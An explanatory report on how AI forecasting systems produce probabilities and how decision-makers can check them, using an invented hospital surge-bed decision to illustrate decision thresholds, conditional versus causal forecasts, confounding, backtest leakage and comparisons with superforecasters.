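# Acting on AI forecasts: what goes wrong and how to check

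## What AI forecasts are and how they enter decisions

An AI forecast is a probability that an artificial intelligence system gives for a future event, such as a 30% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates in December. The systems that make these forecasts, called AI forecasters, are now mostly large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) with access to search and other tools. Statisticians and meteorologists have issued probabilities for decades, but AI forecasters can take a wider range of questions. A person can ask in ordinary words about almost any event whose outcome can be checked, and get a probability within minutes for a few dollars.

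### How an AI forecaster works

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, follows one forecast from start to finish. Some philanthropists had announced a project to end respiratory infections, and the blogger asked a system from the start-up FutureSearch how likely the rate of common colds was to halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had read 16 websites and started three subagents to each research part of the problem. After five minutes, it gave a probability of 7%, with 212 sources. The forecast cost $8.

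The written explanation split the question into conditions that must all hold. Treatments must work against more than 200 viruses, reach the market in time and be used by enough people, and someone must be able to measure the fall in colds. This guards against a common mistake, because conditions that each look plausible can be improbable together. If four independent conditions each have a 50% chance, the chance that all four hold is about 6%. A rival system from the start-up Preseen gave 8.8%, and an experienced human forecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read the ambiguous wording. The agreement is weak evidence, since all three may have relied on the same public sources and nobody will know the answer before 2040.

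*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), from the hedge fund Bridgewater, describes a system in which ten agents work separately on the same question. Each agent writes its own search queries, basing each new query on the results so far, until it settles on a probability. The forecast depends heavily on finding the right base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. A single run is unreliable because the agent may miss a key article or start from the wrong base rate, and because language models give somewhat different answers each time anyway.

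The system combines the ten forecasts. Alur and colleagues found that a model told to read all ten and produce a better number did worse than a plain average, because it gave too much weight to outliers. A supervisor model with a narrower job worked better. It lists the points on which the agents disagree, runs further searches to settle them, and replaces the average only when it reports high confidence in the change. Finally, the system recalibrates the result by pushing it away from 50%, where language models' probabilities tend to cluster.

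In Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, the London start-up Mantic describes a similar approach that combines an off-the-shelf model with a purpose-built way of gathering context. Mantic has also begun to train models specifically for forecasting.

How much a model reads before forecasting seems to matter a good deal. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) tested eight recent models on 287 questions, with and without search. Search improved the forecasts of all eight. Models that read more pages per question tended to gain more (a rank correlation of 0.83), and the gain had little to do with a model's accuracy without search. With only eight models, the pattern is loose. Reading also introduces errors. In the research logs that Wang and colleagues inspected, models gave more weight to a specific rumour about a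 launch date than to a newer official statement, followed box-office predictions that all turned out too high, and applied the production timeline of one coin to a different coin.

Older statistical predictors work from one kind of data and answer one fixed question. A sepsis alert uses vital signs and laboratory results from a patient's record to estimate the risk of a dangerous reaction to infection. A weather model uses measurements of the atmosphere to estimate tomorrow's chance of rain. Because such systems answer the same question thousands of times, their operators can check them against thousands of outcomes, whereas an AI forecaster may be given a question it has never answered before. A language model is also not necessarily more accurate than a specialised one. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), reports no established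 advantage for language models in extending series of numbers, and cites an experiment in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it. Language models are more useful when the data do not yet reflect relevant news. For example, a model that uses only past hospital admissions cannot account for a nurses' strike announced this morning. An AI forecaster can read the announcement and also use the admissions model as one of its tools.

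### How to read and score a probability

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen, as a number between 0 and 1 or a percentage. A 20% forecast of rain means one chance in five. A single outcome rarely proves such a forecast right or wrong, so forecasters rely on scores over many questions. The usual one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over questions. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

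Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives 50 events a 20% chance each, about 10 should happen. Calibration is only part of accuracy, because a forecaster who gives every week the long-run average risk is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a dangerous week from a quiet one. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore splits the Brier score, a measure of accuracy, into calibration and refinement, the ability to separate events that happen from events that do not. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had nearly the same accuracy, with Brier scores of roughly 0.18 and 0.17, but the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency was 11 percentage points for Claude and 6 for GPT-6 Astra. Anyone who weighs a probability against the consequences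 of a decision needs that gap to be small.

AI forecasts are often compared with two human benchmarks, superforecasters and prediction markets. A superforecaster is a person with a long record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting ability, the median superforecaster answer scored 0.111 and the median answer from the general public scored 0.145 (lower is better). The best AI forecasters now come close to superforecasters, at least on tests of this kind. A prediction market trades contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 30 cents, the price implies a probability of about 30%, ignoring fees and other trading costs.

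Each part of Bridgewater's system modestly improves its Brier score on ForecastBench. Alur and colleagues report a score of 0.123 without search and 0.114 with it. A single forecast scored 0.118, the average of ten scored 0.114, and the average with the supervisor's corrections scored 0.1125. Recalibration lowered the score to 0.108. Search made a much larger difference on 64 live market questions, where the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, far worse than answering 50% every time.

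### Who acts on AI forecasts in late 2026

Evidence that AI forecasters exist and perform well in tests is much better than evidence about who acts on their forecasts, which comes mostly from people who sell forecasts.

Hedge funds, lightly regulated investment firms for wealthy clients and institutions, appear in nearly every account of who uses AI forecasts. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky calls them the quickest buyers, and Mantic's chief executive, Toby Shevlane, says he has customers who use its forecasts in trading decisions. The same article reports that Mantic supplies a large American company with scenarios for regulation in its sector and has worked for the British government. It does not identify the company, the department or any decision that a forecast changed. In CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises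 $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026), an investor on Mantic's board describes companies and government agencies that have already integrated the system, but Mantic declined to name its customers. The evidence for all of these uses comes from the vendors or their backers. Bridgewater's technical report is firmer evidence, but it shows only that a hedge fund built a forecaster, not that the fund trades on it.

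Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, leave more of a record, but it seldom shows whether a person or a program placed a bet. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* that the investing app Public now lets customers' AI agents trade on real-world events, or use prediction-market data as a signal for the rest of a portfolio. The product's uptake is not on record. The most striking profit story comes from Preseen's founders, who say that the other co-founder, Theo Summer, turned $35 into about $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months. Summer told Astral Codex Ten that he could not do it again because his system had already taken most of the easy money. In La Gazette France's *L'IA qui prédit l'avenir, de quoi attirer la finance*, Veselovsky says the company sells forecasts instead of running a fund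 because the market of decision-makers is far larger than a fund's potential profits. That may well be true, but the company is looking for customers and has an interest in saying so.

Trading volume does not settle the matter either. Radde (2026), in *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*, attributes most of the growth to sports. But investors increasingly consult these markets' prices before they buy or sell other assets, according to Reuters' *Prediction markets see surge in suspicious trades as popularity explodes* (2026). AI traders help set those prices, so an AI forecast can influence investors who never asked for one.

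### The surge-bed decision

Suppose, as an invented example, that a hospital authority decides each week whether to open surge beds, which are extra beds with extra staff for a rush of patients. Opening the beds costs 1 unit. An overload, a week in which more patients need beds than the staff can look after, costs 10 units. Opening the beds prevents half of the overloads that would otherwise happen. The no-action risk, *p*, is the probability of an overload if the beds stay closed.

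Waiting costs 10*p* on average. Opening the beds costs 1 unit for certain, plus an average of 5*p* for the overloads that happen anyway. Opening is cheaper when 1 + 5*p* < 10*p*, which means when *p* exceeds 0.2. This 20% is the decision threshold, the probability above which acting costs less than waiting. More generally, the threshold is the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would avert, here 1 ÷ (10 × 0.5). It would be 10% if the beds prevented every overload and 40% if they prevented only a quarter. The authority has to supply these figures itself, and a mistake in them can do as much damage as a bad forecast.

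A forecasting error matters to this decision only if it moves the forecast across the 20% threshold, and the resulting loss grows with the distance between the true risk and 20%. If the true risk is 60% and the forecast is 90%, the authority opens the beds, as it should, and the 30-point error does no harm. If the true risk is 22% and the forecast is 18%, the authority keeps the beds closed, and the 4-point error adds 0.1 unit to the average loss (2.2 for waiting against 2.1 for opening). If the forecast is 18% but the true risk is 60%, the error adds 2 units.

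The effect is easier to see over a hypothetical 100 weeks, 20 of which would bring an overload if the beds stayed closed. Sixteen of those overloads fall in a group of 20 high-risk weeks and four in the remaining 80. The table compares four forecasters and gives their Brier scores for the no-action risk.

| Forecast in the 20 high-risk weeks | Forecast in the other 80 weeks | Brier score | Weeks with surge beds | Total cost |
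|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.16 | either none or all | 200 |
| 80% | 5% | 0.07 | 20 | 140 |
| 45% | 15% | 0.10 | 20 | 140 |
| 18% | 5% | 0.15 | none | 200 |

The forecaster who gives 45% and 15% is poorly calibrated but saves the hospital as much as the one whose probabilities are exactly right. The forecaster who gives 18% and 5% has a better Brier score than the one who gives 20% every week, but saves the hospital nothing.

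All this holds for a yes-or-no choice with one threshold. Errors of every size matter to a trader who stakes more money the further her probability lies from the market price, and they would matter to an authority that chose how many beds to open. Readers also have different thresholds. The gap between 7% and 8.8% in the forecast about colds doesn't matter to most people, but it matters to a funder who would back the project at 8%.

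### Where faults enter

Research on the harm that forecasts do is young. For *Good intentions, unintended consequences*, Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 experts from universities and industry to build a taxonomy of forecasting harms. They define harm as unjustly or wrongly setting back the interests of a person or group, and start from a Microsoft framework with four types of harm: injury, denial of important services, infringement of human rights, and erosion of social and democratic structures. Because forecasts usually concern totals, such as demand or admissions, rather than individuals, they expect misallocated resources and damage to whole social systems to matter most. They also suggest that harm spread thinly over many people attracts little scrutiny. One of their examples is the collapse of Target's Canadian business, with a loss of $2.1 billion and 133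 closed stores. A Google data scientist says flawed forecasts contributed to the collapse.

They cover forecasting from historical series of numbers and largely leave out systems that answer free-form questions. A list of injuries also doesn't show where the fault arose, which a hospital needs to know to prevent the next one. A forecast passes through seven steps between the authority's question and the final score, and a different fault can arise at each.

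| Link | Fault | In the surge-bed case |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The probability answers a different question from the one the decision depends on | A forecast of 15% assumes that the beds will open; the no-action risk is 30% |
| Record | Past scores overstate the accuracy to expect now | The system earned its scores on elections, or had access to the outcomes during testing |
| Probability | The stated number does not match the frequency of events | Overloads follow 30% of the forecasts of 18% |
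| Reader | A person gives the forecast too much or too little weight | A manager drops her own correct estimate of 30% for the system's 10% |
| Many readers | Users make the same mistake together because they rely on similar models | Every hospital in the region keeps its beds closed in the same bad week |
| Event | The forecast changes the event it predicts | A public warning keeps patients away, and the overload does not come |
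| Scoring | The action hides what would have happened without it | The beds open, no overload follows, and a sound forecast of 60% looks like a false alarm |

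## Asking a question whose answer bears on the decision

The hospital authority needs to know how much the risk of an overload would fall if it opened surge beds. Most forecasts give only the chance of an overload, so even an accurate forecast can lead to the wrong decision.

### Plain, conditional and causal forecasts

A plain forecast gives the probability of an event without assuming anything else, such as the chance of an overload next week. This forecast includes a guess about whether the beds will be open. A conditional forecast gives the probability of the event given that something else happens, such as the chance of an overload in a week when the authority opens the beds. A causal forecast gives the probability of the event if someone takes a given action, regardless of what would normally prompt that action.

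The conditional and causal questions sound nearly the same in ordinary English. Statisticians write the conditional probability as P(*Y* | *X*) and the causal one as P(*Y* | do(*X*)), where *Y* is the overload and *X* is the opening of the beds. Hospitals tend to open beds when they expect trouble, so open beds are evidence of a bad week. A forecaster should use that evidence to answer the conditional question but not the causal one, because opening beds doesn't cause more infections.

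### How useful beds can look harmful

Suppose 30% of weeks bring a severe wave of infections and the rest bring a mild one. In the past, managers opened the beds in 80% of severe waves and 10% of mild ones. In a severe wave, the risk of an overload is 60% with the beds closed and 30% with them open. In a mild wave, the risk is 5% with the beds closed and 2% with them open. The table shows what the records of 10,000 such weeks, pooled from many hospitals, would contain.

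| | Beds open | Beds closed |
|---|---|---|
| Severe waves | 720 overloads in 2,400 weeks (30%) | 360 overloads in 600 weeks (60%) |
| Mild waves | 14 overloads in 700 weeks (2%) | 315 overloads in 6,300 weeks (5%) |
| All weeks | 734 overloads in 3,100 weeks (24%) | 675 overloads in 6,900 weeks (10%) |

The beds reduce the risk of overload in both kinds of wave. Overloads were still more than twice as common in weeks when the beds were open, because 77% of those weeks had a severe wave, compared with 9% of the weeks when the beds were closed. Severity is a confounder, something that influences both the action and the outcome. An AI forecaster that answered the conditional questions perfectly would give a 24% chance of overload with the beds open and 10% with them closed, and an authority that read those numbers as the effect of the beds would never open them.

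To get the causal forecasts, the authority has to apply the same mix of waves to both actions. With the beds open, the risk is 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 10%. With the beds closed, it is 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 21.5%. Opening the beds lowers the risk by about 11 percentage points. At 10 units per overload, that saves 1.11 units, slightly more than the cost of 1. If the authority knew which kind of wave was coming, it could do better by opening the beds only in severe waves, since opening them saves 3 units in a severe wave and 0.3 in a mild one.

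The plain forecast would also mislead the authority. An overload occurred in 14% of all 10,000 weeks, which is below the 20% decision threshold, but the threshold applies to the no-action risk, which is 21.5%. The plain forecast is lower because it is based on managers opening the beds in most severe waves, as they have before. If the authority kept the beds closed because of this forecast, it would remove the protection that made the forecast low.

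Conditional forecasts still have uses. An ambulance service that hears the beds have opened, and knows nothing else about the week, should plan for a 24% risk of an overload. It didn't make the decision to open them, so it can treat that decision simply as evidence about the wave.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes how American researchers in the 1990s trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home without the treatment that kept them alive.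 The researchers noticed the problem because that model consisted of readable rules. They decided against using a more accurate neural network on patients, since it might have learned the same pattern, or others like it, without anyone noticing.

Language models can make the confounder easier to see, because they write out their reasoning. In FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, an employee describes asking Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause more than $1 billion in damage, with and without an American law pausing the training of the most advanced models before the end of 2026. Claude's forecasts were 62% with the law and 8% without it. It put the chance of such a law at 1.5% and reasoned that Congress would pass one only after a severe shock, which would probably also have caused the damage. On that reasoning, the first forecast is higher because the law would be a sign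 of such a shock, not because a pause would make a disaster nearly eight times more likely. The rarer the action, the more a conditional forecast depends on whatever could have brought it about. Anyone who receives a pair of conditional forecasts should therefore also ask for the probability of the action itself and check the explanation for reasons someone would take it.

### Turning conditional forecasts into causal ones

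Prediction markets have the same problem. In a conditional market, traders bet on an event and get their money back if the condition doesn't come true. Dynomight points out in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that the prices give only conditional probabilities, however skilled the traders are. One remedy is to make the decision at random, though few authorities would do this with hospital beds. If a coin toss determined whether the beds opened, open beds would no longer be a sign of a severe wave, and the conditional and causal forecasts would agree.

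Another approach is to ask many conditional questions and combine the answers. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, the group behind ForecastBench, have suggested that AI forecasters could do this. The user lists the circumstances that affect both the action and the outcome, then asks for the risk under each action in every combination of them. For each action, the user averages the answers, weighting each combination by how common it is and using the same weights for both actions. The calculation above did this with severity as the only circumstance. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, so comparing two actions takes 2,048 forecasts, which is far too many for a human team but feasible for an AI forecaster.

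The result is correct only if the list includes every important influence on both the action and the outcome. Suppose managers also opened the beds whenever a nearby emergency department was about to close. If the list omits those closures, the beds will still look less useful than they are. The list must also exclude anything the beds change, such as how long ambulances wait outside, because holding the wait fixed would hide part of the benefit. The forecaster also needs some basis for an answer in every combination. If managers had opened the beds in every severe wave, the records would contain no severe wave with the beds closed, and the forecaster would have to estimate that risk from general knowledge. At least one company has tried something similar, but there seems to be no study of how well it works.

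FutureSearch has a simpler method for what it calls decision forecasts. It tells the system to imagine advising the person who is about to decide, and to forecast the outcome under each option as a separate hypothetical, including how other people would react. FutureSearch limits the method to cases that meet four conditions: a specific person decides, that person supplies the context, the decision comes soon, and it is hard to reverse. Each condition is meant to stop the forecaster from speculating about how the decision came about. If a committee decides, for example, the forecaster may start to consider what would make its members agree. A grant decision usually meets all four conditions, but the law to pause AI training doesn't, and FutureSearch acknowledges that it has not fixed that example.

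The company reports no test of whether these forecasts are accurate. It says they seem to work as well as advice from a great human forecaster, judging by their reasoning, and it points to the track record of its ordinary forecasts. Neither is evidence that the system gets the size of an effect right. The four conditions also don't remove all confounding. A funder who decides alone, soon and irrevocably still tends to fund the better applications, so the forecaster could treat the grant as a sign of quality.

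### How well AI forecasters handle these questions

An AI forecaster that scores well on ordinary questions may still do poorly on conditional or causal ones. In an early test by the Forecasting Research Institute, in about 2025, models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones and seemed partly to misunderstand the concept. The only available account of the result is brief, second-hand and without scores, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The institute's researchers expect models to improve gradually at conditional questions and are preparing a better measurement.

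Causal forecasts are even harder to test, because only one of the two options is ever carried out. If the authority opens the beds, nobody sees what would have happened with the beds closed. The institute has turned to Freeciv, a free computer game in which civilizations expand, trade and fight, because researchers can save a game, change one thing and play both versions to see the difference.

Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, gave models a report on a game at turn 60 and asked what would happen later. In two small trials, they switched a civilization's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. All nine models forecast the altered game better after learning of the change, with an average gain of 0.013 to 0.062. The informed forecasts could still be poor. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 for its ordinary forecast and 0.360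 for the forecast that took the new government into account, which is worse than answering 50% every time. With an empty condition in place of the change, the score was 0.165, so the wording alone doesn't explain the worse score. The researchers call these trials demonstrations and have not yet released a test of conditional questions in which the condition arises naturally during the game.

In a larger Freeciv experiment by a different group, *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eleven models predicted the effects of 11 kinds of change, such as adding money or altering a civilization's attitude towards its neighbours. In the main setting, ten of the eleven predicted the direction of the effects better than chance. Forecasts of the size of the effects were scored on a scale where a perfect forecast gets 1 and a forecast of no effect at all gets 0. If a change really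 adds 100 gold and the model predicts 250, the error is 150, and the score is 1 − 150/100, or −0.5. All eleven models scored below zero, so a user who assumed that nothing would change would have been closer to the truth on average. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08, and nine scored below −0.3.

Much of the error came from overreaction. The models moved their forecasts about as much for dummy changes, which had little or no relevant effect, as for real ones. A hospital could run the same check by asking its AI forecaster how repainting a ward would affect the risk of overload. If the forecast moves several points, there is good reason to doubt the system's estimate for the beds.

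The surge-bed decision depends on how much opening the beds lowers the risk of an overload. Opening them costs 1 unit and an overload costs 10, so it is worth doing only if it lowers the risk by more than 10 percentage points. A forecaster that correctly predicts that the beds help, but estimates a 6-point effect as 12, leads the authority to spend money on beds that aren't worth it.

Better information seems to help. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities, its score for effect size rose from −0.60 to 0.13. A hospital could similarly give the forecaster the results of earlier trials of surge beds, so that it doesn't have to guess their effect.

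The experiment also suggests that the best forecaster isn't necessarily the best adviser. Kimi K3 was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at ordinary forecasts, but a game-playing agent did slightly worse with Kimi's advice, and better with Sol's, than when it reviewed its own plan. The comparison covered only four advisers and 36 game worlds. Freeciv's computer players also follow fixed rules, unlike patients and hospital managers, and neither Freeciv study tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The results give reason to doubt an AI forecaster's estimates of effect sizes until someone tests them in the relevant field, but they don't show how large the errors would be in a hospital.

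### When a prediction is enough

Some decisions don't need a causal forecast. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare an official who considers paying for a rain dance during a drought with another who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella. The rain dance is worthwhile only if it causes rain. The umbrella has no effect on the weather, so a good forecast of rain is enough. In general, an action *D* can change a payoff Π directly or by changing the outcome *Y*:

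dΠ/d*D* = ∂Π/∂*D* + (∂Π/∂*Y*) × (∂*Y*/∂*D*)

The term ∂Π/∂*D* is the direct benefit of the action. For an umbrella, it depends on whether it rains, so estimating it requires a prediction. The remaining term depends on how the action changes the outcome, which generally requires a causal estimate, but for an umbrella it is zero because carrying one doesn't affect the rain.

Kleinberg and colleagues apply the idea to hip and knee replacements. Recovery takes months, so a patient who is likely to die soon of something else has little to gain from the operation. A doctor can use a prediction of early death to spare such a patient a painful operation, without knowing how surgery affects survival.

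Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, are much more sceptical. They examine systems that use machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and base decisions on those predictions, such as COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. After reviewing 387 reports, articles and other documents, they argue that such systems share flaws that undermine their claimed benefits, and that people should treat any such system as illegitimate unless its developer shows how it avoids these flaws. One flaw is that a good prediction needn't lead to a good decision. If a system correctly predicts that a defendant will miss a court date, the judge still doesn't know whether the defendant needs to be in jail or would turn up after a text reminder.

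The two positions are closer than they look. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a paper on bail decisions, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues estimate that an algorithm's predictions could reduce crime, but say that the benefit depends on spelling out how predictions lead to decisions, what the decision-maker values and what would have happened under other decisions. The critics object to using predictions as a substitute for this work. All four critics later co-wrote *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) with a larger group of researchers. That paper treats introducing a prediction system as an intervention with effects of its own. The critics' default verdict of illegitimacy concerns decisions about individuals and doesn't automatically apply to a forecast of total demand for beds, though such a forecast also leaves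 a gap between prediction and decision.

Surge beds are useful only because they prevent overloads. If the authority knows from good trials that the beds prevent half of all overloads, it needs only a forecast of the risk without them, because the benefit is proportional to that risk. If the effect varies from week to week, the riskiest week may not be the best week to act. Suppose so many nurses are ill in one week that opening the beds would lower the risk only from 80% to 75%. That would save 0.5 units, less than the 1 unit it costs to open them. In a quieter week, the beds might lower the risk from 30% to 10% and save 2 units. An authority that looked only at the risk would open the beds in the first week instead of the second.

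### Writing the question

Even a correct causal forecast is of little use if it concerns the wrong event. Forecasting questions need resolution criteria, the rules that determine whether the event has happened, and these may not match what the decision-maker cares about. *Mantic Monday*, a column on Astral Codex Ten, describes traders who foresee events well but lose their bets on such technicalities. A hospital could plan for the wrong danger for the same reason. If a question defines an overload as every bed being full at midnight, it excludes an afternoon when patients fill the corridors but half the beds are free again by evening. The authority would get an accurate forecast of a rarer event and might keep the beds closed.

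A clear-cut proxy can still be worth using because it makes the forecast easier to score. The authority should then check its records for how often the proxy and a real overload occur together. If staff are overloaded in twice as many weeks as the midnight count indicates, a threshold meant for real overloads doesn't apply to forecasts of the count.

Unstated assumptions about policy cause a different kind of error. Two forecasters might agree about the wave, the staff and the effect of the beds, but one assumes that the beds will open and says 10%, while the other assumes that they will stay closed and says 21.5%. They seem to disagree about the danger, and the average of about 16% describes neither situation. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that some of the wide disagreement about the dangers of AI arises because some forecasters expect strict regulation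 and heavy spending on safety and others don't. The essay offers no data on how much of the disagreement this explains. Its remedy is to state the assumed response in the question, which takes almost no effort and also helps with forecasts that change behaviour once people hear them.

FutureSearch's customer guide, *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, recommends a conditional forecast when the condition is outside the user's control and a decision forecast when the user controls it. The user still has to choose the right type and describe the alternatives. "Don't open the beds" could mean carrying on as usual, postponing routine operations or sending patients to another hospital, and the benefit of opening the beds depends on which is meant.

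It isn't clear how much of this work an AI system can do. In *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions* (2025), Adler, a superforecaster who writes forecasting questions for a living, found leading models poor at drafting them. But his employer, Good Judgment, sells human forecasting, and the models he tried are now about a year old. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that no benchmark measures the work that comes before a forecast. Until one does, the person making the decision should check the question before sending it.

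For the surge beds, a usable question might be: "If the authority keeps the surge beds closed from Monday to Sunday and carries on with routine operations, what is the probability that on at least one day more patients will need beds than the staff on duty can look after? Use the attached infection and staffing reports. Assume that a coin toss decided whether to open the beds, so the decision is not evidence about the coming week." The authority should ask the same question with the beds open and compare the difference between the two probabilities with 10 percentage points.

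## Checking the forecaster's track record

Once the authority has a usable question, it needs a reliable forecaster. Companies that sell AI forecasts usually cite a track record, which the authority can assess with four checks. The system should have made its forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, and on questions like the authority's. It should also have done better than a fair alternative, over enough forecasts that luck is an unlikely explanation.

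### Forecasts made before the outcome

The safest test is to collect forecasts and score them once the outcomes are known. This can take months, so developers often use a backtest instead. They give the system only information from before some past date and ask it about events that have happened since. The weakness of a backtest is that information about the outcome can reach the forecaster, which is called leakage.

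Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several ways this happens. Search engines let users ask for pages published before a certain date, but publishers update old pages without changing the date, and a sidebar on an old page may show today's headlines. One search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limited to January–September 2024, returned a page dated 14 January that highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which wasn't announced until October.

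Even an unaltered page can leak information about later events, because a present-day search engine selected it. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" in pages from before 2020, they got results about American politics, although the date had no strong link to politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. In a backtest about a strike, a search engine might favour an old article that predicted the strike over one that dismissed the idea. Removing pages that mention later events doesn't solve this problem.

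Leakage can also come from what the model learned in training. Developers state a knowledge cut-off date as a guide for users, but they don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had a stated cut-off of October 2023, and its answers denied any knowledge of later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cut-off was November, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to 15 November. They caution that this could have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit. A safer rule is to test a model only on events after its release.

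The choice of questions can also give away the answers. Suppose a researcher in 2025 runs a backtest with the 2021 question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known by 2025 only if it was "no". A system that knows the date of the test can work this out without forecasting anything. Paleka and colleagues found giveaways of this kind in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and at least 10% in another.

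Questions written afterwards from news reports have a different bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody would have thought to ask this in advance, which suggests that the answer is yes. Even simple classifiers could use such clues to get more than 80% of the yes-or-no answers right in that question's set.

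A well-known 2024 claim shows how much these faults can matter. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, announced that a bot built on GPT-4o was superhuman, forecasting better than experienced people and about as well as crowds of them. In a backtest on 177 questions, the bot had a Brier score of 0.093 and the human crowd had 0.095. Without recalibration, the bot scored 0.100, worse than the crowd. Critics soon showed that Google's date filter, one of the test's safeguards, let through an article dated August 2022 that contained updates from April 2024.

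Danny Halawi, who had built an earlier AI forecaster, then ran the bot on 324 newer questions. It scored 0.195 and the crowd scored 0.141. The newer questions may differ in difficulty from the original ones, so the bot's 0.195 isn't directly comparable with its earlier 0.093. But the crowd clearly beat the bot on the same questions, which contradicts the original claim. Halawi published this check in a social media thread, and other researchers wanted someone to review it. Today's systems are far better than that bot, but a backtest of any system can go wrong in the same ways.

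Leakage sometimes has little effect on a backtest's score. Alur and colleagues used a language model to look for later news in the search results used in their own backtest, and checked 502 cases by hand. They estimate that about 1.65% of search results leaked later information. When they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five suspicious results, the Brier score rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. This is reassuring, although the automated check missed 9 of the 25 leaks in the hand-checked sample and wasn't designed to detect articles that ranked highly because of later events.

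A buyer can avoid most of these problems by asking for forecasts that the vendor filed with a third party before the events happened. The vendor should supply all of them, since a company that chooses which forecasts to show can make almost any system look good.

### Questions like the user's

Even a record of live forecasts may be weak evidence of how well a system predicts hospital bed use if the forecasts were on other subjects. In an early version of ForecastBench, about half of the 6,402 questions came from a database of armed conflicts, according to a count that Paleka and colleagues reproduce. Only 297 concerned healthcare or biology, and 215 of those were generated from Wikipedia pages using fixed templates. A system that forecasts hospital admissions badly could therefore still do very well on the whole benchmark.

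An average Brier score can also hide poor forecasts of rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions about events that have a 50% chance of happening and 50 about events that have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but answers 50% to the other questions scores 0.125. Another has no special insight into the rare events but improves the score on the other questions from 0.25 to 0.15. This forecaster scores about 0.10 overall, which looks better. A hospital that worries about rare overloads might still prefer the first forecaster. It should ask for separate scores on health questions, especially for forecasts between about 10% and 40%, where an error could most easily move the forecast across the 20% decision threshold.

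A track record also describes a particular version of a system. The start-up Cassi, whose system now leads ForecastBench, has changed how it gathers and organises information since January 2026. Such changes usually improve a system, but when a vendor replaces the underlying model, the resulting system has a shorter track record than the company does.

### A fair comparison with people

The best-known evidence that AI forecasters match superforecasters is the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026. ForecastBench collects forecasts before the outcomes are known, so it avoids the problems of backtests. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the other half are generated from data series such as share prices. Overall, entries from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically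 indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On the market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the median superforecaster answer, which no AI system had done before.

The institute reports a p-value of 0.41 for the overall comparison between Cassi and the superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The test therefore found no convincing difference, but this doesn't prove that the two are equal, because a test with too few questions will usually miss a small difference. The institute says its results are more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

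The human forecasts are two years old. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post analysing the benchmark's public data, reports that 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their data questions had known outcomes, and each type of question counted for half of their overall score. The newer AI systems answered different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty to compare them. It acknowledges that this comparison becomes less reliable over time.

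Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, replied eight days later in *Not So Fast*. The company objects to comparing AI systems that keep improving with a human score that stays fixed. It adds that the superforecasters hardly updated their answers and worked mostly alone, whereas randomised trials have found that teams do better than individuals. It also complains that some supposedly difficult market questions, such as whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, are unlike the problems that decision-makers bring to it.

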